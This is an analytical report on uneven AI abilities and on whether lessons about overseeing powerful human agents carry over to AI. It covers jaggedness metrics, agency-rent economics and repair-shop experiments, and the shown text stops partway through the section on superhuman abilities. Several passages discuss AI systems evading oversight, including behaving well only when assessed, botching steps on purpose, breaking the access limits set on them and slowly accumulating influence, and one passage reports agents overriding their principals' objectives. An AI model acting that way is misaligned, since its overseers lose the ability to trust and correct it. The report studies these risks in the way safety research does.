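# Uneven AI abilities and how far lessons about powerful human agents apply to them

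## Uneven AI abilities and the human lessons in question

AI researchers use the word "jaggedness" for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human pattern. AI systems in 2026 have a mix of abilities that no human employee has ever had. They help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they lose track of what they are doing in long, ordinary errands, and robots still fail at most household chores.

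Uneven abilities make it hard to decide how far to trust an AI system, because nearly everything people know about trusting a capable subordinate comes from experience with other people. Shareholders have experience with managers, patients with surgeons, and presidents with generals. People have drawn rough generalisations from that experience about how powerful agents behave and how to keep them in check. This report calls these generalisations human lessons. A human lesson transfers to an AI system if the conditions that make it true of people also hold for that system. It is far from obvious that they hold for a system whose pattern of abilities differs so much from a person's.

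### A short history of the idea

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that researchers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, but found it nearly impossible to give one the eyesight and coordination of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because natural selection has had a very long time to refine them, and that abstract reasoning feels hard because it is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, not because it is especially hard in itself. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. One critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, thinks it describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on and cannot predict which ones will turn out to be easy.

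Language models then changed the pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a handful of examples but could not reliably do simple sums, which computers had always been good at. AI abilities were still uneven, but the weaknesses had changed, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that relies on one particular weakness.

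The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper that *Organization Science* published in 2026. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and randomly selected each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On an assignment about inventing and launching a product, consultants using GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard's own account of the study, the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

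The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which the right answer depended on both a spreadsheet and easily missed remarks in interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the prompting overview. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants adopted its wrong conclusion.

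GPT-4 is an old model, so those percentages don't show what AI can do in 2026. The reason for the failure is less dated. The AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks about equally hard to a person, and its output reads just as well either way. Difficulty is a decent guide to what a human colleague can do, because someone who handles the hard part of a case usually handles the easy part too.

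In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner credits the term to Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the experiment, and its spread partly to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Her examples include models that scored around 50% on PhD-level science questions in 2024 but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, ran a small shop in the company's office, setting prices and chatting with customers. It did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

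*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why users find this unevenness hard to get a feel for. It places all possible questions along a line, with the true answer varying along it like a random walk. The AI has the true answer at scattered known points and fills in the stretches between them, so its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users care about the error at their own question but usually see only a figure for overall quality. A question placed at random on the line is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one, because wide gaps take up more of the line. If the known points fall independently at random (a Poisson process), the gap that a question lands in is on average twice as long as the average gap, so users meet more error than they would expect from the average gap. A larger model has more known points, so its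 gaps are narrower and its average quality is higher, but some gaps are still much wider than others.

Researchers also use "jagged" in other senses. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one or longer reasoning lowers accuracy. For the question of human lessons, the relevant comparison is between AI and people.

### Putting a number on it

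Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define jaggedness by comparison with people. They use a capability profile, which lists a system's level on each of a set of abilities, measured against a stated group of people. An ability is superhuman if the system outdoes nearly all human experts at it, and subhuman if it does worse than an ordinary competent adult. A system is jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, so a system that is better than people at everything, or worse at everything, can still count as smooth.

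For each task $i$ they compute

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's score, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. The fraction is the z-score, the number of standard deviations the system is above or below the human average. Z-scores above $C$ (for instance, 3) are set to $C$, and those below $-C$ are set to $-C$. This clipping stops one enormous score from outweighing all the others and avoids infinite values for tasks that people cannot do at all.

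The jaggedness index $J$ is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

$J$ ranges from 0, for a perfectly smooth system, to $C$. The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a competition mathematics exam marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

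| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.96 points above the human average on the mathematics exam, and dividing that by 3.5 gives a z-score of 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 23.2 points below the human average, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 away from it, so $J$ is 1.50. (With only two tasks, $J$ is always half the distance between the two z-scores.) The same steps give a $J$ of 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model did much better on the puzzles.

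Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method. Two tasks are too few to measure a model, let alone establish a trend between two models. The index also depends on which tasks are chosen, even when the model stays the same. If someone added two more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored +1.99, its $J$ would drop from 1.50 to 1.30. The list of tasks therefore needs a principled basis, and the candidate lists differ widely in size. Psychologists' theories of cognition have ten or twenty broad categories, while official catalogues of working skills range from 232 activities to about 14,000 skills.

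The choice of human comparison group matters just as much. People who take the AIME are a selected group, which is why the paper calls their average an expert average, while the puzzle average comes from a broader sample. The mathematics score would stand out even more if it were compared with the scores of ordinary adults.

People's abilities are uneven too. Morris and colleagues deal with this by using whole groups as the baseline, which is reasonable, but human lessons come from experience with individuals, some of whom have very uneven abilities. By a rough calculation, if people's scores followed a bell curve and skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at visual puzzles, about one person in five would show a gap between the two as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in thirty would show a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Abilities in people tend to go together, so the true shares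 are presumably smaller. Still, a gap of this size on two tests would not make a person extraordinary. An argument that AI is a stranger sort of agent than any human needs much larger gaps, or gaps between abilities that almost always go together in people.

### What clipping hides

The index cannot show much larger gaps. If people average 50 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a system that scores 81 has a z-score of 3.1 and one that scores 400 has a z-score of 35. With $C = 3$, both z-scores become 3.

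The limit is also lower than it sounds. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 has a z-score above 3, so if the baseline is the whole adult population, several million living people exceed the limit. A competent professional mathematician and a system far better than any living mathematician would get the same score. Morris and colleagues concede that clipping imposes a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance. Either choice would make the limit easier to interpret but leave it well within the human range.

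Tests also have ceilings. A perfect score on the AIME is a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is 1.57. A system that never made a mistake on either would have a $J$ of 0.47 and look mildly jagged only because the two tests have different maximum z-scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes profiles over ten mental faculties, also cautions that even a highly representative sample of people is unlikely to capture everything that people can do.

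This doesn't matter for some purposes, but it matters a great deal for human lessons, because many of them hold only up to a certain gap in ability. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon. That works if the first surgeon is good, and it still works, with more effort and expense, if he is the best in the country. But if an agent is far enough above everybody, nobody can give a useful second opinion. This safeguard stops working somewhere between "slightly better than the best people" and "far better", and $J$ would be the same on both sides of that point. The index is therefore useful for describing the shape of a system's abilities, but it cannot determine which human lessons transfer.

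### The profile in 2026

Mathematics is AI's clearest superhuman ability. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research group Epoch AI built with expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch published a correction addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch repaired twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

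OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 scored 98% on the corrected set, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that within days the model had also solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to discount the exact percentage slightly. The breadth is still impressive, because the problems span most of modern mathematics and a human specialist knows only a small part of it.

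More recent evidence of AI ability comes from mathematical research rather than a benchmark. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that it passed several checkers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that he acknowledges the AI far surpassed him towards the end.

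Successes like this are a selected sample. In October OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of the 4,000 long-standing problems it had set them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That is about 9%. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the agents failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a cleaner test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems with no human help and a budget of $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. Working mathematicians have left these problems unsolved, so even 3% is more than nearly any human expert would manage at that price. But such a low success rate is also a reason to doubt claims that AI can now simply do mathematics on demand.

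AI's lead over people is harder to establish in software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate mathematics and software scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So even the strong abilities are uneven, and the best system for mathematics is not the best for software. But the index ranks models against each other, so a score of 167 does not show whether the model is better than a good engineer, or by how much.

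Direct evidence on coding needs discounting too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a one-year gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair bugs in existing software. It also cites evidence that models locate the buggy file much more often in the benchmark's own projects than in others, which suggests that they had memorised some of the material. These results support describing models as strong at software work, but not as superhuman at all of it.

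The two weak abilities that matter most for what follows are long-horizon coherence and physical action. Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal, and to a correct picture of the situation, over many steps. Research from a fellowship programme that Anthropic ran in the summer of 2025 found that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, a growing share of models' errors is inconsistent and serves no goal. On physical action, Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks. According to Understanding AI, models may still "struggle to plan a wedding" even when they can solve the hardest mathematical problems.

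### Principals, agents and rent

On the human side of the comparison, economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. When a homeowner hires a roofer to fix a leak, for example, she is the principal and the roofer is her agent, and she does not inspect the roof herself.

Suppose the cause is a slipped tile, and the roofer would have accepted £150 to fix it. He tells her the job will take a full day, charges £600, and finishes in an hour. The extra £450 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains, beyond the pay it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Here, the roofer gains because he knows the fault is small and she doesn't know how long he spent fixing it.

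An agent can earn a rent without lying. The homeowner might knowingly offer £250, with the last £100 due only after the first heavy rain, to give the roofer a reason to work carefully. That £100 is also a rent, and she pays it because it costs less than hiring somebody to supervise him.

She can also keep the rent down by asking for photographs, getting a second quote, or telling the neighbours. Each of these depends on facts about roofers that are so ordinary nobody mentions them. A second quote helps because the next roofer knows about as much as this one. Holding back money helps because her roofer wants it. Telling the neighbours helps because he will be looking for work on the same street next year.

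An AI system earns no wage, so "the pay it would have accepted" has no obvious meaning for it. The nearest equivalent of a rent would be anything the system obtains that its principal did not intend to grant, such as more computing power, wider access, or an outcome favoured by its training but not by its instructions.

Jaggedness also makes it harder to tell why an agent did something badly, a judgement that principals make all the time without noticing. If an excellent roofer leaves an obvious hole, the homeowner concludes that he was lazy or wanted a second job, because she knows that he could have done better. She can't conclude the same about a brilliant AI system that botches an easy step, because the system may simply be bad at that step. This ambiguity would also make it harder to detect a system that botched the step on purpose.

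### The lessons at issue

Five human lessons come up again and again when people reason about powerful AI.

1. Watch the work. Auditors sample the accounts, and senior surgeons stand beside junior ones. Watching works when the watcher can tell good work from bad, and can do so more cheaply than by repeating the job.
2. Reward and punish. Bonuses, promotion, dismissal and prison keep people in line if they want or fear what the principal controls, and if they expect to be around when the consequences arrive.
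3. Keep the agent dependent on others. A general cannot feed, arm and move an army alone, and a finance minister needs clerks, banks and a vote in parliament. Anybody whose cooperation is necessary can refuse it.
4. Make plotting risky. Conspirators have to recruit, every recruit might inform on them, and failure can cost a career or a life. Most people with a grievance therefore never start.
5. Do not infer conduct under power from conduct without it. A deputy who has been modest and obliging for ten years had reasons to be, and those reasons vanish on the day he takes over. This lesson is a warning about evidence, where the other four are ways of keeping control.

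Overseeing AI's work is already difficult in mathematics. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof. When OpenAI announced a partial solution to another famous problem, on the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics, it convened five outside physicists to assess it. They accepted the result but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They instead checked that the Lean code matched the problem.

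Machine checking now does part of the work that human readers used to do, but it has its own gaps. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the verified code for OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. Mathematics at least has such a check. Toner's example of a field without one is business strategy, where nobody has a good way to tell now which strategies will have worked years later.

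Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with highly uneven abilities may lack the breadth to carry out complicated plans across several domains by itself. It would still need people to make up for its deficits, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control than one with even abilities. They also describe the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman competence in a narrow domain but too little common sense to use it safely. They present both as possibilities for future research to test.

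The question is whether lessons from powerful human agents apply to an agent with this profile. One view is that they do, because a system with serious weaknesses needs people's help, leaves traces and makes mistakes much as a human agent does. A second view is that a few superhuman abilities are enough to make the lessons fail, since an agent does not have to be good at everything to get around the people in charge of it. A third view is that there is no general answer, and each lesson has to be tested against the specific abilities the agent must have or lack for that lesson to hold.

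## The view that human lessons still hold

People who think human lessons carry over to AI start from the fact that most customers of surgeons and mechanics get roughly what they paid for, though few could do the job as well themselves. They draw on economic theory, which explains why clever agents usually take only limited advantage of the people who hire them, and on experience with experts whose customers understand very little of what they are buying.

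### Hanson's argument from economics

The economist Robin Hanson made the theoretical argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a slow catastrophe instead of the usual sudden one. In his scenario, people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as high profits or few complaints about the police. The systems become so good at meeting these goals that they manipulate customers, regulators and investors. Some also come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control.

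Hanson replied that Christiano is describing agents failing their principals, a problem economists have studied for decades. He finds it plausible that the losses grow in proportion to the activity. An owner who delegates twice as much would then get about twice the value and lose about twice as much to rents and poor service, so she still gains overall. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the literature.

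In Hanson's reading, principals lose more when neither they nor rival agents can see what the agent knows and does, when results are a noisy measure of effort, when the agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. He does not list the agent's intelligence as a factor. Economists typically assume that the agent is "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart", as he puts it, and the rents in their models are still modest.

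He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who inherits a fortune or a throne and has to choose people to manage it. He suspects that the child does better on average by picking more capable ministers, or by living in a country where ministers are generally more capable.

### Where a rent comes from

A small example shows how intelligence can be irrelevant. A homeowner hires a man to clear her gutters. She pays him a flat fee for the visit, plus a bonus if the gutters don't overflow in the first storm. The probability that they don't overflow is 0.9 if he works carefully and 0.5 if he rushes. Working carefully costs him £10 in extra time. She can withhold the bonus but can't fine him, so he always receives at least the flat fee.

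Call the bonus $B$. Careful work earns him $0.9B - 10$ on average and rushed work earns him $0.5B$, so he works carefully only if

$$0.9B - 10 \ge 0.5B, \quad\text{which means}\quad B \ge 25.$$

With a bonus of £25 he collects £22.50 on average. Of that, £10 makes up for his extra time and the other £12.50 is rent. She has to pay the rent because a man who rushes still collects the bonus half the time. (If he could hand over a deposit of £12.50 in advance, she would get all of it back. Agents with something to forfeit are cheaper to manage.)

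Now suppose she asks for a photograph of the gutters and pays the bonus if it shows them clear. It will show them clear with probability 0.9 if he worked carefully and 0.1 if he rushed. The condition becomes $0.9B - 10 \ge 0.1B$, so a bonus of £12.50 is enough. He collects £11.25 on average. The rent drops to £1.25 because she has better information, although he is as clever as before.

More generally, let $c$ be the cost of careful work, $p$ the chance that careful work earns the bonus, and $q$ the chance that rushed work earns it. Then

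$$B = \frac{c}{p-q}, \qquad \text{rent} = pB - c = \frac{cq}{p-q}.$$

The agent's intelligence can change the numbers in the formula, though it is not itself a term. A more skilful man might need only £5 of extra time to do the job properly, which would halve both the bonus and the rent. The child monarch would benefit from ministers like that. A man who is clever in a different way might doctor the photograph, which raises $q$. With $c$ at £10 and $p$ at 0.9, raising $q$ has the following effect.

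| Chance that rushed work earns the bonus ($q$) | Bonus needed | Average bonus she pays | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £12.50 | £11.25 | £1.25 |
| 0.5 | £25 | £22.50 | £12.50 |
| 0.7 | £50 | £45 | £35 |
| 0.8 | £100 | £90 | £80 |
| 0.9 | No bonus works | – | – |

In the bottom row, he can fake the photograph perfectly, so it looks good with probability 0.9 whether or not he did the work. Rushing saves him £10, so no bonus for a good photograph will make him careful. She can go back to paying him a bonus when the gutters hold, at a rent of £12.50. If he can also hide an overflow from her, she has nothing left to base a bonus on.

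So rents are not always modest. They rise steeply as faking gets easier if he can hide an overflow and she has only the photograph to go on. But there is a limit to how much she can lose, which favours Hanson's view. Suppose gutters that hold are worth £100 to her. Careful work raises the chance that they hold by 0.4, so it is worth £40 to her on average. At $q = 0.7$ a bonus for a good photograph would cost her £45 on average, which is more than careful work is worth, so she offers no bonus and puts up with rushed work. The man then earns no rent. Hanson's term for the wider problem is "agency failure", in which the principal gets less of what she wants even if the agent gets no richer. She loses the benefit of careful work, but she is no worse off than if she had never considered a bonus.

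How easy it is to manage an AI system with uneven abilities depends a lot on what it is good at. A system that is superb at the job and clumsy at covering up bad work would be easier to manage than most people, while one that is bad at the job and superb at hiding it would be expensive or useless.

### Kings, courts and missing models

The example does not allow for the man stealing the silver. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised roughly this objection to Hanson. Economists mostly study agents in places with working institutions, where somebody punishes an agent who takes too much. Hanson's own illustration comes from politics, where there may be nobody to punish the agent. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward probably died soon after. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator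 removed him after 36 days on the throne.

These cases show that a capable agent can be ruinous, but not how often it happens. Anybody who searches for deposed child kings will find some, and advisers have deposed plenty of adult kings too. Testing Hanson's argument would require checking whether ministers overthrew child kings more often than adult kings, and nobody in the exchange counted. Similar rates would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability between ruler and minister doesn't add much danger.

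Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the economic literature, consulted several specialists in contract theory, and confirmed that most models assume a court that enforces whatever the parties agree. They worried about this less than Armstrong did, because the assumption could hold while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other AI systems do the enforcing. They also argued that people who found they could not hold AI systems to an agreement would promptly stop using them. That would work against a system that breaks small agreements early on, but it seems to overlook a system that keeps every agreement until it can break an important one, since people would have no reason to stop using it before then.

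Carlier and Davidson's more damaging finding is that these models rarely feature an agent smarter than its principal. Hanson relied on models in which the agent reasons perfectly, but the principal usually does too. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found two models with a principal less rational than the agent. They also noted that results in this field are brittle, in that a small change in a model's assumptions can change the best contract completely. And most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out harmful actions the principal didn't foresee.

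Hanson has said that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent exist, and that they don't produce huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked three papers. The reader replied that in each paper, either the agent was less rational than the principal or both were equally limited. Unless better examples turn up, this part of Hanson's case has very little support.

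Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually large rents. He said it doesn't. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents, and the harm would come from how they later used their influence. Similarly, the gutter man could save each £12.50 and eventually buy the whole street. The homeowner might then have good reason to worry, but a model of gutter-cleaning contracts would not have predicted the purchase.

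In his reply, Hanson objected to Carlier and Davidson's statement that he took the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. He had claimed only that people who think the AI case is radically different bear the burden of argument. He added that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions, so the accusation is no reason to ignore this one.

He is right about the burden of proof for AI systems that resemble the agents economists have studied, where a customer can check the agent's results and replace it. But the burden shifts when somebody identifies an assumption that fails for AI and explains why that matters. Carlier and Davidson did this for the assumption that the principal reasons as well as the agent. They did not show that rents become large when it fails, and nobody else in the exchange produced a model in which they do. The economics therefore gives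 decent support to human lessons where the principal can check the work and replace the agent, and very little guidance elsewhere.

There is a little direct evidence from AI systems. In a comment on Hanson's post, S. Phelps and R. Ranson described a 2023 experiment in which shopping agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who had what information, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values from its training. If newer systems are like GPT-4 in this respect, hidden information may affect them less than it affects people. But both models are now very old, and the task was simple.

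### Ministers who can judge a plot

Few economic models include an agent who might take the principal's place. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working on one, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, about dictators and their right-hand men. He describes it as an agency model with the "peculiar feature" that the agent can try to become the principal. He builds on *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 paper by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, which he credits as the first model of how autocrats trade off loyalty against competence.

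Egorov and Sonin argue that a competent minister is more dangerous because he is better at judging when betrayal will benefit him. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plots against a king succeed, and that a minister gains 10 from joining a successful plot and loses 20 from joining a failed one. A minister who can't tell which plots will succeed expects $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20 = -5$ from joining any of them, so he stays out. A minister whose judgement is right nine times in ten expects $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ from any plot he thinks will succeed, so he joins it. The same punishment therefore deters only the minister with poor judgement.

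This directly challenges the child monarch example. Hanson asks whether abler ministers would leave the child worse off, and in this model they could. But one of the paper's two authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often no good for precise estimates. So the model can explain why a ruler might prefer a mediocre minister, but it can't establish how often able ministers betray their rulers.

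Choosing loyalty also has drawbacks for rulers. In a later working paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler who represses his opponents lowers the threat to himself but has more to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and makes worse decisions. If people likewise accepted only AI systems too weak to be dangerous, they would give up much of the benefit of AI.

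Jaggedness might help avoid this problem. Human ministers who are good at running the treasury probably tend to be good at sizing up a conspiracy too, so a ruler can't get the first skill without some of the second. An AI system could have one without the other. As long as a system was brilliant with budgets and hopeless at judging its chances in a coup, it would be a better minister than any human.

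### Experts and their customers

Everyday dealings with experts offer another kind of evidence, because the expert really does know more than the customer. Economists call repairs, medical treatment and legal advice "credence goods" because customers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. People who ask an AI system for work beyond their own abilities are in much the same position.

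Experts do take advantage of this. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested how computer repair shops treat customers with insurance. The average bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80% when the shop learned that an insurer would reimburse the customer. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about the cost.

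When an insurer was paying, only the chance that somebody would object to the bill changed, not the shops' knowledge of computers. This fits Hanson's claim that an agent's gains depend on what others can see and do about them, and it counts against the idea that experts take as much as their knowledge allows.

The same three economists ran a more detailed experiment in German repair shops, described in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023). They bought twelve identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so the machines beeped and would not start. A technician who opens the case can see the problem immediately and fix it without spare parts. The laptops went to 119 shops. Some shops received no information about the fault, while others received a customer's guess or a price limit by email.

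| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38.21 |
| A correct guess, that the memory was at fault | €44.85 |
| A price limit of €50 | €47.09 |
| A wrong guess, that the main board was at fault | €84.50 |
| A price limit of €200 | €86.86 |

A wrong guess roughly doubled the price, and a correct one did not lower it. A single bill of €450 accounts for part of the increase, and the average without it is €67.10. Customers can't tell whether their guess is right, so sharing one costs them money on average. Price limits didn't protect them much either, since about a third of the shops given a €50 limit charged more. A principal with a little knowledge is apparently no better off than one with none, and sometimes worse off, which is a problem for anybody who hopes to manage an AI expert by learning a bit about its subject.

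Mentioning a second opinion did not help customers either. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) found that telling a repair shop about another expert's opinion neither made a successful repair more likely nor reduced the price, possibly because the shop assumes that a customer on her second visit is tired of searching and will accept the next offer. Mentioning a second quote does not seem to make the expert more honest, but a customer can still benefit from comparing the two quotes and picking the better one.

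Other customers' experience was more useful. In the second part of the 2023 study, shops with better online ratings charged less, even though reviewers mostly commented on friendliness and whether the repair had worked. This pattern held for reviews that Yelp considered reliable, but among those it considered less reliable, shops with better ratings charged more.

The damage was limited, which is encouraging for the view that human lessons hold. Of the 117 shops that did any work, all but one got the laptop running. When the customer offered no information, the average price was close to the usual diagnosis fee of about €36. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that roughly 40% of shops charged an amount that suggests some mistreatment. Cheating was common, but a customer who knew nothing about computers typically lost only a few tens of euros.

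The knowledge gap was enormous, so something else must have kept the losses small. The customer can see whether the laptop starts, and no sensible owner would pay more for the repair than the laptop's value of about €540. The shop also needs other customers, some of whom will leave reviews. Some of an AI system's work may be just as easy to test, such as a program that either runs or crashes. Business strategy, Toner's example, is much harder to test. Reputation might work better for AI than for repair shops, because thousands of customers can report on the same model. But a model that can detect when someone is assessing it could earn a good record that doesn't reflect how it behaves the rest of the time.

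Experts also depend on other people for almost everything outside their speciality. Even the best surgeon in the country needs an anaesthetist, a hospital and somebody to repair her car. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that a highly jagged AI would need people to make up for its weaknesses. They add that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, rarely rely on one narrow skill and require a system to combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They therefore treat improvement in a system's weakest abilities as a warning sign, because the protection those weaknesses provide fades as developers fix them.

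### Skill and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view without relying on models of agency. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can still keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

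They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, rather than with unaided people, as is usual. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with that help. Chess is an exception, since a human player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow the program's advice. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, because most don't require very fast calculation, and in many, chance limits how well anybody can do.

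In particular, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrow. Evidence that AI can persuade people to donate to charity would not refute it, since, as they point out, people often donate voluntarily. But a dishonest agent doesn't always need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. For example, customers with insurance had little reason to object to an inflated repair bill.

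Research mathematics may be becoming another exception, judging by Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof. A person who can't follow the argument adds little by watching the AI work.

That matters less for Narayanan and Kapoor because, for most uses, they reject having people review all of an AI system's work. Either reviewers approve work without really checking it, or the reviews make the system so slow that it loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, many of which do not require the supervisor to match the system's skill. One is the principle of "least privilege", under which a system can use only the files and tools it needs for its task. Others include circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and designs that let people reverse what it has done. Banks already do something like this when they cap how much a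 trader can lose, which they can do without understanding the trader's strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that incentives work comes from companies. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that poor safety helped to cause these failures. The sample is small, but the people who build and sell AI systems still fear fines and lost customers, so lessons about reward and punishment can apply to them even if they don't apply to the AI. This only helps if the company can control its own system. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where licences and customers matter less.

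*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

Limits on access are the strongest part of their case, since they can work even when nobody understands what the agent is doing. But they only work if the agent can't remove them. A cap on losses works on a brilliant trader because his talent for trading doesn't help him break into the bank's computers. An AI system that writes excellent software may also be good at breaking into the computers that enforce its limits.

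## The view that a few superhuman abilities break the lessons

People who think lessons about powerful humans don't apply to AI extend the worry about broken access limits. They think a system that loses track of ordinary errands may still be good at the few things that let an agent get around the people in charge of it.

The argument has four steps.

1. Power over other people rests on some abilities and not on others. Skill at breaking into computers can give an agent power, while skill at recognising faces or folding laundry almost never does.
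2. An agent therefore needs to outdo people only in the abilities that matter for power.
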